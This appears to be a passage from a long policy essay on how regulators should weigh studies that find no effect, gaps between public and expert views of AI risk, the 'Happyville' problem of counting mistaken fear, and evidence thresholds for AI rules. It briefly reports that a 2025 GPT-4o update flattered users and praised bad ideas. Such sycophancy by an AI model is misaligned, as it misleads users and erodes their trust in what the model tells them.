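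The sensible way to judge whether a finding of no effect still applies is to check whether the feature studied still works in much the same way and whether similar people still use it. There is no formula for how long such a finding stays valid. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue for evaluating platforms continuously, as companies probably already track clicks and viewing time.

### What well-powered null results do rule out

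These are all good reasons to discount a null result, but someone determined to believe in a harm could use them to discount every one, even those that are strong evidence.

Abadie (2018), in *On Statistical Non-Significance*, argues that in very large studies a null result is often more informative than a significant one. Few effects are exactly zero, and a large enough study will find almost any nonzero effect significant, however trivial. A null result is therefore surprising and should move our beliefs about the effect strongly towards zero.

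The 2020 Meta experiments could also detect small effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, found that people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the election reported an improvement of 0.060 s.d. in their emotional state. If leaving Facebook had also greatly reduced polarisation over those weeks, the researchers would probably have detected it.

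Some null results are direct evidence that there is no effect. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, the French experiment on leaving Facebook, reports Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. For polarisation between parties, ideological groups and ethnic groups, the factors were between 0.06 and 0.14. The data were therefore roughly 7 to 17 times more likely with no effect than with an effect of the kind the researchers had considered plausible. Halsey cites a recommendation to treat a ratio of 3 as moderate evidence and 10 as strong.

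We can also put a rough limit on the total effect, including spillovers. The largest reduction in affective polarisation within the confidence interval for five weeks off Facebook was 0.062 s.d. In the voting experiment, the total effect was about 5.7 times the direct one. The same ratio here would give a total of about 0.35 s.d., or a third of the 1.1 s.d. by which affective polarisation has risen in the US over recent decades. This is a crude extrapolation from votes to attitudes, and effects that build up over years could exceed it. But blaming Facebook for most of the rise requires assuming either a large build-up or much stronger spillovers.

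Repeating the same kind of experiment will not settle that question. Suppose the regulator with a 60% belief in a harm also thinks there is an even chance that, if the harm is real, experiments on individuals can't detect it at all. A null result from a study that would otherwise have 80% power should then lower the belief to about 48%, instead of 24%. Further null results from similar experiments could never lower it below about 43%, because they could all miss the harm for the same reason. One good study of whole schools or towns would be more informative than several more experiments on individuals, and if it also found nothing, the regulator's belief should fall a lot.

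Felton, who defends the idea that social media may have harmed teenagers, accepts that it should be testable in this way. If the harm comes from everyone using social media at once, studies of whole schools or countries should find larger effects than comparable studies of individuals. If they keep finding no effect, the case for that explanation weakens.

A regulator can reasonably ask anyone who demands a rule how large the harm is, who suffers it, and what finding would change their mind. Some people will have no answer because nobody has done the right study yet, which is a reason to commission one. But a regulator should not feel bound by a fear that no possible finding would count against.

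## Why does the public judge AI risks differently from experts?

People rarely fear a technology because of studies they have read, so even a strong study that finds no harm may do little to reassure them. Psychologists have studied how people judge risk since the 1970s, mostly by asking about hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides, and much of what they learned applies to AI. They still disagree about whether the public is making mistakes or considering things that experts leave out. For AI, the answer seems to depend on the harm.

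### Where the public and experts disagree

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares 2024 surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts (sample sizes from Rossi, 2026, *When experts and the public see AI differently*). More of the public than of the experts were extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs (56% against 25%) and about losing human connection (57% against 37%). But the same share of each group (55%) was highly concerned about bias, and slightly more experts (70%) than members of the public (66%) were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

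Experts worried about as much as the public about how AI systems go wrong, which is the subject they know best. The gap was widest on jobs, and someone who designs language models has no special knowledge of labour markets. Experts also expected to gain more, with 76% of those surveyed saying AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Their employers seem to matter too, since 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private firms.

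The public has grown more worried about AI since 2024. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The comparable figure for experts was 39% in 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap*, but AI has improved a great deal since then.

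*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) shows more clearly what the two groups disagree about. The team asked 1,100 German adults and 119 AI researchers, most of them in Germany, about 71 things AI might do within ten years. Each participant rated 15 of these scenarios for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value, on scales converted to run from −100 to 100. *AI & Society* published the study as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

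On average, the public rated the risk at 35 and the experts at 19. The experts also rated the scenarios as more likely to happen, at 25 compared with the public's 13, so lower expectations of AI do not explain their lower risk ratings. The averages hide large differences between scenarios.

| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
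| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| independently drives cars | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| divides society | 44 | 42 | 58 | 47 |
| controls what messages we receive | 65 | 52 | 65 | 56 |

The public was more worried than the experts about driverless cars and loss of control, while the experts were more worried about AI dividing society or controlling what messages people receive. Those last two scenarios are the closest to the complaints about feed algorithms.

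The experts thought heavy job losses from AI were more likely than the public did, but both groups rated the risk about the same. They disagreed about whether the losses would be bad. The experts rated the overall value of such losses at 3, or roughly neutral, and the public rated it at −34. Perhaps the experts expected new jobs to replace the old ones, or expected to benefit themselves. Either way, a better forecast of how many jobs AI will destroy would not resolve this disagreement.

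We shouldn't rely heavily on any single row, because only about 25 experts rated each scenario. The experts were also younger than the public (median age 36.5 against 51) and more often men (78% against 48%), so part of the gap may reflect age and gender rather than expertise. The ratings look like quick reactions, too. The public rated the destruction of humanity at −43 for overall value, less bad than AI supervising people's private lives, at −51. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that such brief scenarios capture feelings more than considered judgements.

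### Whether the public tells one AI risk from another

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some, imposes requirements on "high-risk" ones and leaves most of the rest to voluntary standards. *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the public sorts systems in the same way, using responses from 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the US. Each participant assessed four of 48 systems, which ranged from software that summarises books to software, banned by the Act, that predicts from someone's personality whether they will commit a crime.

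Participants rated the danger that 48 AI systems posed to 13 rights and values, such as health, privacy and democracy, on a scale from 0 to 6. They considered all the systems moderately risky. The systems that the Act bans scored higher than those it leaves mostly unregulated, but by less than one point on every measure. Most participants wanted all the systems regulated and none banned. Even for the least popular of the prohibited systems, only about one in four wanted a ban.

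Lima and colleagues think the gap may arise partly because people can't tell a book summary from a crime prediction, but they also suggest that participants wanted a minimum standard for every system, as many legal scholars do. Each system was described in a single line, so cautious participants may have imagined the worst version of it. The study also compared the public's judgments with the Act's categories, which legislators settled partly by political compromise, rather than with experts' ratings.

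### How people judge risk

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts on risk ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. Laypeople's rankings depended more on other qualities, which Slovic grouped into two main factors: dread of hazards that seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic or unfairly shared, and fear of hazards that are new, invisible or poorly understood.

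The public tends to find AI both frightening and unfamiliar. In 2025, Robert Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, about the polling. In his summary, he attributes much of the public's apprehension to fears that AI will erode basic human abilities and can't be controlled. But unfamiliarity probably doesn't fully explain why people see AI as risky. Brauner and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw it as riskier.

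People also judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), a review of Slovic's collected papers, describes an experiment in which people learned how many Americans die in car accidents each year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They overestimated tornadoes and homicide, which make the news, and underestimated diabetes and stroke, which seldom do. Sunstein accepts that the heuristic is often sensible, because past events are a fair guide to future ones when people have no better information. It misleads people when dramatic events get more attention than common ones. A single convincing deepfake of a politician, for example, gets far more coverage than the thousands of posts that involve no AI deception.

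Public concern about a danger can reinforce itself. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein, describes how a few vivid reports get people talking about a danger, which makes it seem more plausible and gets more people talking. Some people join in because they take others' concern as information, while others hide their doubts to avoid looking callous. Activists, companies and politicians can start such a cascade on purpose. Cascades can also form around real dangers, so identifying one doesn't show whether the fear is justified.

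Strong feelings also make people less sensitive to probability. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) draws on experiments by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. In one, people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Probability mattered far more when the penalty was losing $20. People would then pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. The Americans who told YouGov they were concerned that technology will end the human race may likewise have been reacting to the outcome, and we can learn little from their answers about how likely they think it is.

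Sunstein makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign a probability at all. Focusing on the worst case may then be reasonable. Some of the catastrophic harms people fear from advanced AI may be such cases.

Finally, people tend to think that others are more easily influenced than they are themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983. It fits the British poll in which people thought social media had been worse for the average person than for themselves. In *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* (2023), Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi found that seeing others as more easily influenced was the best predictor of how dangerous people considered misinformation, especially when they were thinking of strangers. Someone can support strict rules on AI persuasion with no reason to think AI has ever changed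 their own mind.

### What the gap should mean for policy

Sunstein concludes from this that regulators should usually follow actual risk rather than perceived risk. One of his main examples is a late-1980s project in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared its experts' priorities with the public's. The public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts rated "high". The experts gave that rating to indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, but the public ranked both last. The agency noted with concern that its spending followed the public's list. Sunstein argues that this leads to more deaths, because money spent on a small risk is not available for a larger one.

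Slovic argues that laypeople and experts are often answering different questions. A count of deaths leaves out whether the victims chose the risk and whether the people who profited also bore the danger, and most people think both matter. For example, a driver killed by their own mistake and a pedestrian killed by software that a company was testing on public roads each add one to the total, but someone who minds the second death more isn't mistaken about the facts. Slovic calls this way of judging risk a "rival rationality" and wants regulation to be democratic as well as technical.

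Slovic and Sunstein also read the evidence differently. Slovic reported that laypeople, when asked directly, estimate annual deaths roughly in line with the official figures, which suggests that their fears reflect values. Sunstein stresses the large errors that the same research found in their estimates. They could both be right, since people might know that cars kill more Americans than tornadoes do and still be badly wrong about how many die from either.

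The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argues in *Risk*, a 1989 guide for a committee of the US National Research Council, that few controversies are only about the size of a risk. Many are really about who benefits or who holds power. He notes that analysts who add up total costs and benefits seldom remind readers that the totals don't show who bears the costs. His argument fits the dispute over AI and jobs quite well, and also the complaint that social media companies have too much political power.

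Dan Kahan of Yale Law School, Slovic and two colleagues went further in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of a later book by Sunstein. They argued that people's beliefs about danger express their idea of a good society. People who distrust inequality and commerce readily believe that industry is dangerous because that justifies restricting it, while people who prize individual freedom doubt the danger because they don't want those restrictions. If so, a dispute that seems to be about facts is partly about values, and a government that leaves it to experts may decide between those values without public debate.

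Sunstein answered in *Misfearing* (2006) that Kahan and colleagues had described a reason people misjudge risks. People pick up beliefs from those around them and let their moral commitments influence their view of the facts, but neither habit makes the beliefs true. He accepted that a democratic government should respond to people's values, but not that it must act on a factual mistake just because people with particular values share it.

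On that narrower point, Sunstein's argument seems stronger. If someone wants a chronological feed because they believe it will show them less misinformation, the 2020 Facebook experiment is relevant, whatever their politics. But his answer works only where facts and values can be separated, and Kahan and colleagues are right that separating them is often hard. For instance, choosing to measure affective polarisation rather than a tilt towards one party involves a judgement about which harm matters.

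Fear of AI also doesn't yet seem to divide people along the lines Kahan would expect. In Pew's 2024 survey, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation of AI than too much. Lima and colleagues found very similar ratings in all four countries. However, party and nationality are crude substitutes for the cultural outlooks that Kahan measured. The agreement also may not last through a few years of political argument.

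### The dispute over misinformation

The same disagreement appears in research on online misinformation. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) argues that public debate wrongly assumes that the average person sees a lot of false and inflammatory content, that algorithms are mostly responsible, and that social media is a main cause of wider problems such as polarisation. The paper reviews behavioural research and concludes that exposure is low on average and concentrated among a small group who already want such content. Research on extremist YouTube channels similarly found that a tiny, dedicated audience does most of the viewing.

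Budak and colleagues wanted platforms held responsible for the small groups with heavy exposure. They also wanted more research outside the US and Western Europe, because evidence from other regions is thin and moderation there may be weaker.

Ullrich Ecker and colleagues disputed the general picture in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (*Nature*, 2024) and *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2025). They argue that misinformation is fairly common under any reasonably broad definition and that experiments show that it changes beliefs and behaviour. They also worry that policymakers will treat low averages as a reason to do nothing.

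Much of this difference depends on what counts as misinformation. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined experiments on persuasion with data on what American users saw in early 2021. They estimated that posts flagged as false by fact-checkers reduced intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine by 0.05 percentage points per user. They estimated that unflagged posts that raised doubts about vaccines reduced it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much, because far more people saw them. One of the most viewed was a mainstream newspaper's story about a doctor who died after being vaccinated.

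The two papers, both co-written by Watts, are compatible because outright falsehoods reach few people, while misleading but accurate stories reach many. The 2.28 points is a model's estimate of intentions, not an observed number of vaccine refusals. Still, it suggests that the public may be right that what people read on Facebook did harm, but wrong about which posts did it. A rule against false posts would not have covered the newspaper story, and a rule broad enough to cover it would restrict accurate journalism.

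### When public alarm is evidence

Alarm is evidence of a harm to the extent that people would be less alarmed if the harm weren't there. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a product is harmful, and widespread alarm is twice as likely for a harmful product as for a harmless one. The alarm should raise the regulator's estimate to about 46%. If a cascade, in which people become alarmed because others are, would have produced just as much alarm about a harmless product, the estimate should stay at 30%.

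Complaints therefore deserve most weight when people independently describe something that happened to them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that its formal evaluations had looked good and missed the problem users reported, although some of its own testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off.

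Public alarm also matters more when a company has relevant evidence and won't publish it. Fischhoff observed that people often withhold such information to protect trade secrets or to avoid turning opinion against them. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* published leaked Facebook research that included surveys of teenagers about Instagram. Among the girls, 32% said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook objected that on most other problems, teenagers more often said Instagram helped. Self-reports about causes are also weaker evidence than an experiment. But parents had been raising this worry for years while the company held data on it that outsiders couldn't see. A regulator who dismissed the parents for lack of published studies would have been relying on the company's decision not to publish.

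First-hand experience shows people only some of the risks of AI. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot, such as asking it for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and asked what might go wrong. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often missed those that come from how companies build and release the systems, such as collecting people's data improperly.

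A regulator who waits for complaints will hear about invented facts long before misused data. Hiring software that unfairly rejects an applicant may produce no complaint at all, since the applicant sees only the rejection. In the EPA's comparison, the public put radon, a gas that nobody can see or smell, at the bottom of its list.

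## Should public fear count when studies do not support it?

Although people can overlook a real danger such as radon, they can also be very frightened of something that experts have tested and believe to be harmless. A regulator then has to decide whether the fear itself is a reason to act. Economists have argued about this for decades, often using drinking water as the example. Even a mistaken fear causes distress and leads people to spend money, and a government can reduce both, so evidence that something is safe may not settle the question.

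### The Happyville problem

In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) asks readers to imagine that they direct environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. The drinking water contains a natural contaminant, and every resident believes it may be causing the town's above-average cancer rate. The residents insist on a very expensive treatment system, and each is truly willing to pay $1,000 a year for it.

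Ten of the world's best risk assessors, several of whom work for an anti-cancer campaign group, have tested the substance and found no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. They say nobody could ever prove it harmless, but they would all stake their reputations on its being so. The director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents remain unconvinced and frightened because they distrust all government officials.

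Portney asked whether the annual benefits of removing the contaminant are $1,000,000, zero or something in between. He gave no answer of his own.

Economists usually measure a benefit by what people are willing to pay for it, which in Happyville comes to $1,000,000. This method appeals partly because it lets people judge for themselves what is good for them. But the residents want to pay for less cancer, and the treatment system won't give them that. People also willingly pay for useless medicine, and hardly anyone would treat the price as a measure of how much good it did.

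Portney also assumed, for simplicity, that the director knows what residents would really pay. A real regulator would probably have to ask them in a survey. *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks* surveyed people about a chemical in plastic bottles, a herbicide and traces of prescription drugs in drinking water. People who thought they faced a high risk were willing to pay more to reduce it. But even those who weren't sure the risk applied to them said they would pay very large amounts, so their answers may not be a reliable measure of the benefits. This fits the electric-shock experiments, in which probability made little difference to what people would pay.

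### Populist and paternalist regulators

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compared two directors who both maximise the welfare of the town's residents. The populist director uses the residents' beliefs about the water, while the paternalist uses their own, which in this case are the experts'.

A populist regulator might clean the water because the public fears it. Salanié and Treich find, more surprisingly, that a paternalist might clean it too, because a paternalist must consider how citizens respond to regulation.

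For example, residents who think their tap water causes cancer may buy bottled water. This is averting behaviour, which means spending money or effort to avoid a risk one believes in, whether or not it is real. The paternalist considers the money wasted, and cleaning the town's supply would save it if residents then went back to the tap. A cheap enough treatment system would therefore be worth installing even if it prevented no cancer.

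There is good evidence that people spend money this way. Lavaine, in *Pollution de l'eau au Mexique et risques environnementaux*, used data from Mexican municipalities between 2000 and 2011 and found that households spent more on bottled water after several incinerators were introduced, even though the health risk from drinking the tap water was close to zero. In *Risk Perceptions of Arsenic in Tap Water and Consumption of Bottled Water*, people estimated their risk as a probability, and those who gave higher estimates spent more on bottled water.

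Averting behaviour can also be dangerous. Someone who is afraid of flying may drive instead, which is riskier over the same distance. Even a regulator who cared only about deaths and injuries would then have a reason to reduce the fear.

People can also underestimate a risk, and *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* examines both mistakes. In many situations, the best adjustment to a rule depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk. This is plausible partly because both mistakes do harm. People who overestimate a risk do too much to avoid it, while people who underestimate it expose themselves too often, and making the hazard smaller can help both groups.

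### Worry as a cost

People who fear that their tap water causes cancer may lose sleep over it even if they keep drinking it. Adler (2004) argues in *Fear Assessment* that expert regulators should count fear and anxiety as welfare losses, alongside deaths, injuries and compliance costs. But he doesn't think perceived risk should determine regulation, because fear is only one of many effects a regulator has to weigh.

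Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, built a similar idea into an economic model in which well-being depends on both objective and perceived risk. In an earlier version, *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, he assumed that policy should aim at people's expected welfare rather than their preferences, which sometimes requires paternalism. Beliefs still matter, because worry makes people suffer and mistaken beliefs lead to poor choices.

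In the model, a government can respond to a risk that people misjudge by paying to reduce it, taxing or otherwise changing the price of the risky choice, or paying to correct people's beliefs. For example, it might tax fatty food if people underestimate how bad it is for them.

This puts the answer to Portney's question between zero and $1,000,000. The benefit of cleaning the water is the averting behaviour and worry it would spare residents, not the value of the cancers they wrongly think it would prevent.

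### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that cleaning the water costs $600,000 a year and would end residents' fear completely. That fear costs each resident $300 a year in precautions and $200 in worry. Each resident is willing to pay another $500 for a lower risk of cancer. The four regulators below differ only in what they count.

| Regulator | Counts | Annual benefit of cleaning | Decision at $600,000 |
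|---|---|---|---|
| Populist | Everything residents would pay | $1,000,000 | Clean |
| Paternalist | Cancer only | $0 | Don't clean |
| Paternalist | Cancer and averting behaviour | $300,000 | Don't clean |
| Paternalist | Cancer, averting behaviour and worry | $500,000 | Don't clean |

Only the populist cleans the water at this price. At $400,000, the paternalist who counts worry would clean it too, and at $250,000 so would the paternalist who counts averting behaviour but not worry. The paternalist who counts only cancer would never clean it at any price, and would leave residents $500,000 a year worse off than they need to be.

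The populist's decision also depends on Portney's assumption that everyone is frightened, which is rarely true of real fears. If only 500 residents were frightened, their combined willingness to pay would be $500,000, so even the populist would refuse to clean the water. If 700 were frightened, the populist would clean it, and if everyone shared the cost equally, the other 300 would each pay $600 a year for something they don't want.

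A paternalist would struggle to get the figures for averting behaviour and worry. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues that choosing the best policy takes extensive knowledge of people's preferences and behaviour, which planners rarely have. It recommends that researchers study how to plan with credible partial knowledge.

For example, suppose the director is sure about the $300 but knows only that worry costs each resident between nothing and $500. Cleaning the water would waste $300,000 a year if worry costs nothing, while refusing to clean it would forgo $200,000 a year if worry costs $500. A director who wants to avoid the larger possible mistake would refuse. If worry might cost as much as $700, the same director would clean the water, because refusing could forgo up to $400,000.

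### Information instead of regulation

The director could also try to reduce the fear directly. Suppose an information campaign costs $100,000 a year and halves the losses from averting behaviour and worry, saving residents $250,000. Its net gain would be $150,000. A paternalist who counts both kinds of loss would conclude that cleaning the water for $600,000 produces a net loss of $100,000. The campaign is the better choice unless cleaning costs less than $350,000, which would bring its net gain above $150,000.

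Governments routinely warn the public about risks it underestimates, such as smoking. *Rational Benefit Assessment for an Irrational World* argues that they should be just as willing to correct people who overestimate a risk. Correcting people's beliefs leaves them free to choose, whereas banning something harmless takes away an option because people wrongly fear it.

A populist director would judge the residents' welfare by their own beliefs. If the residents are right about the water, persuading them to drink more of it will give some of them cancer. The director would therefore have to count the campaign as harmful, even though the experts consider it the cheapest way to help.

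The campaign has to reduce the losses by more than 20% to be worth its $100,000 cost. If it would either halve them or do nothing, it needs a better than 40% chance of success. In Happyville, the director has already explained the evidence well many times, without effect, so another campaign would probably waste the money.

Salanié and Treich (2005), in *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism*, note that public authorities seem unable to reach a consensus on disputed risks, and suggest that this may be because the authorities lack credibility. If people's views of danger are tied to their values, as Kahan and colleagues argue, a leaflet from an agency they see as hostile is unlikely to change their minds.

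Personal experience may be more persuasive than official statements. In a large, nationally representative survey, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) found that people's own experiences with tap water influenced their beliefs about its risks more strongly and consistently than other people's experiences did. Only their own experiences made them more likely to drink bottled water. If the same is true of reassurance, the director might do better to let residents choose a laboratory to test their tap water. Residents who distrust the director might still trust a result they had arranged themselves.

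### Whether counting fear encourages it

If regulators count fear as a cost, anyone who frightens the public strengthens the case for a rule. In the worked example, cleaning the water isn't worth $600,000 to a paternalist who counts worry. But if an activist or a company that sells water filters frightened residents enough to raise the cost of worry from $200 to $350 each, the benefit would rise to $650,000, and the paternalist would clean the water. The fear would have grown without any change in the water's safety, and the town would spend $600,000 a year to remove a fear that used to cost it $500,000.

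This objection is serious because a government known to respond to fear would give activists, companies and politicians a reason to start the kind of cascade that Kuran and Sunstein described.

But refusing to count fear doesn't make the losses go away. A sensible compromise is to count fear when choosing between ways to reduce it, but to be much more reluctant to use it to justify rules that restrict other people. An honest information campaign, for example, doesn't reward those who spread the fear.

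If all that mattered was whether residents felt safe, the director could install a fake treatment system. It would cost almost nothing and reassure residents as well as the real one until somebody found out. Most people would object, partly because it is a lie and partly because the residents would then have been right to distrust their officials.

Regulators can make a similar mistake without meaning to deceive anyone. Labels on AI-written political messages may reassure voters, but in the experiment on AI-written policy arguments, labels did not make the messages less persuasive. If the danger is real, this reassurance can increase it, because people who feel protected may stop being careful.

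### The cost of refusing

A director who ignores the residents also risks losing their consent. They have asked for something they are willing to pay for, and an official they already distrusted has refused on the advice of experts they don't believe. If the director later finds a contaminant that really is dangerous, the residents may ignore the warning.

Cleaning the water costs only $100,000 a year more than the fear does, or $100 per resident. A director who thinks keeping the town's trust is worth more than that should clean the water, even while agreeing with the experts about the risk. This is probably the best argument for giving in to a mistaken fear, but it applies only when giving in costs little more than the fear itself. If the treatment system cost $5,000,000, the director would have to put an implausibly high value on trust to justify buying it.

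Giving in might not build trust either. Residents might take the new treatment system as proof that the water was dangerous all along and that officials had lied. They might also doubt that the system works, since the same officials would be running it. In that case, the director would be spending $600,000 a year and residents would still be afraid.

### Who should pay for a harmless substance

Portney then asked readers to suppose that the contaminant came from a company instead of from nature, that a state-of-the-art survey had produced the estimate of $1,000 per resident, and that someone had sued the company. He asked those who had put the benefits at $1,000,000 whether they would support a judgment of $1,000,000 a year in damages, given that the best experts could find no evidence that the substance causes cancer.

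Many people who would let the residents buy their treatment system would probably hesitate to make the company pay for it. These positions can be consistent. In the original problem, the frightened people pay for their own reassurance, as they might for anything else they want, whereas in the lawsuit they would be seeking the money from a company that, as far as anyone can tell, did them no physical harm.

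The residents still lost the money they spent on bottled water. They would not have bought it if the company had kept its chemicals out of the supply, and a court might reasonably think the company should pay for it. The argument is much weaker for the $500 per resident that reflects cancers nobody will get.

Damages based on fear would also give companies a reason to avoid substances that frighten people, even if less well-known alternatives were more harmful. Similarly, if a regulator set fines for AI companies by the level of public alarm, a company might remove a feature that people dislike and keep one that harms them without their noticing.

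### Applying this to feed algorithms

Social media feeds are a useful test case. Many people fear that ranking software divides their country, but the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no detectable effect on dislike between the parties. Australia's proposal to let users opt out of algorithmic feeds is one possible response.

The evidence on feeds is much less reassuring than the evidence in Happyville, where experts had tested far higher doses than anyone drank, because the Facebook experiments could not test the effects of long-term or nationwide use. A regulator should therefore give some weight to the possibility that the public is right. In the worked example, a director who thought the true cancer risk was a fifth of what residents believed would count another $100 per resident, and cleaning the water would then break even at $600,000.

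Averting behaviour may also be less wasteful here than in Happyville. The simplest way to avoid a feed is to leave the platform, and people whom researchers paid to leave Facebook in 2020 knew less about the news but felt slightly better. The effects may differ for people who leave because they are worried, but a regulator can't assume that everyone who quits out of fear is worse off, like someone who buys unnecessary bottled water.

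The director of Happyville has to make the same decision for everyone because the town has one water supply, but a platform can give each user a different feed. An opt-out lets people who fear the ranked feed avoid it without taking it away from those who prefer it, which mostly avoids burdening some people because of other people's fear. An opt-out is also much easier to defend on weak evidence than a ban, although people who opt out may see more posts from untrustworthy sources.

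An opt-out would do little for people who worry mainly about harm to others, and the YouGov polls suggest there are many of them. Someone who thinks the ranked feed is turning their neighbours against each other will not feel much safer after switching it off on their own phone. To address that concern, a regulator would have to change the feed for everybody, which would make it worse for people who like it as it is. The regulator can't judge from polls whether that is worthwhile, because they measure people's concern but not what they would give up to reduce it.

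## How much evidence should a regulator need before acting?

The director of Happyville had ten experts who would stake their reputations on the water being safe. AI regulators seldom have that kind of assurance and usually face a harm that is plausible but unproven. Some people tell them to wait for proof, while others say that waiting is reckless. How much evidence they need depends mostly on how bad the consequences would be if they acted needlessly or failed to act when they should have.

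### The basic threshold

A rule is worth its cost if:

p × e × L > C

Suppose an AI harm would cause $20 billion in losses if it is real and nobody acts. A rule would prevent half of that loss and cost $1 billion, including any benefits it takes away. If the harm is real, the rule saves $10 billion, so its expected savings exceed its cost whenever the probability that the harm is real is above 10%.

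At these costs, the bar for acting is low. A regulator who was 60% confident that a harm exists might lower that to 24% after a strong study found no effect. The rule would still be worthwhile, so the regulator could keep it without ignoring the study. A second such study would lower the regulator's confidence to about 6%, and the regulator should then drop the rule.

A regulator who insists on being 95% sure before acting is in effect assuming that the rule costs 95% as much as it would save if the harm were real. Most rules cost less than that.

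The threshold also differs from one rule to another. The table compares three invented responses to the same possible loss of 20.

| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Pays when p is above | Best of the three when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5% | 5% to 11% |
| Required safeguards | 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 11% to 87.5% |
| Ban | 8 | 0.9 | 44% | above 87.5% |

A ban would be better than doing nothing once the regulator is 44% sure, but the safeguards would be better than a ban until the regulator is 87.5% sure. How much evidence a regulator needs therefore depends on which action it is considering. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) similarly suggests that weak evidence supports only more research, somewhat stronger evidence supports disclosure, and even stronger evidence supports controls.

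The formula treats all gains and losses as if they fell on one person. But the cost of a rule falls mostly on companies and their users, while the harm it is meant to prevent may fall on people who never chose the product. If a regulator gave those people's losses double weight, the threshold for the safeguards would fall from 10% to 5%.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel describes the argument that deciding what counts as sufficient evidence always involves a value judgement about how serious each kind of error would be. Two experts can agree about every study and still disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. Scientists often demand very strong evidence before they accept that one thing causes another, which makes sense for a journal, since a false finding misleads other researchers. A regulator who uses the same standard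 also adopts its judgement about which error is worse, perhaps without noticing.

### Waiting for better evidence

The formula assumes the regulator must act now or never, but a regulator can often wait. Suppose p is 15%. Requiring the safeguards now has an expected gain of 0.15 × 10 − 1, or 0.5. If a conclusive study is due in a year, the regulator could wait for it and act only if it confirms the harm, for an expected gain of 0.15 × (10 − 1), or 1.35. Waiting is better because it has an 85% chance of avoiding the cost of a useless rule.

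This assumes that no harm happens during the year. Acting now would be better if more than about 57% of the preventable harm would happen before the study was finished and could not be undone. The case for acting now is also stronger if the rule is easy to repeal. If the regulator could drop the safeguards after a reassuring study, having spent only a fifth of their cost, acting now would have an expected gain of 1.18, and waiting would be better only if less than about 11% of the harm happened in the meantime.

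Delay is especially damaging when harm compounds. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes that the costs of early intervention, such as adding guardrails after testers find a weakness, are often linear and additive. If the harm grows faster than linearly, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour precaution.

Economists have also asked whether the prospect of better science should itself make a society more cautious today. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, tested the idea with a model in which a society consumes a good that may prove toxic. The damage depends on consumption in two periods,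 and scientists learn more about the toxicity between them. The paper compares two societies that face the same risk, one of which expects better research.

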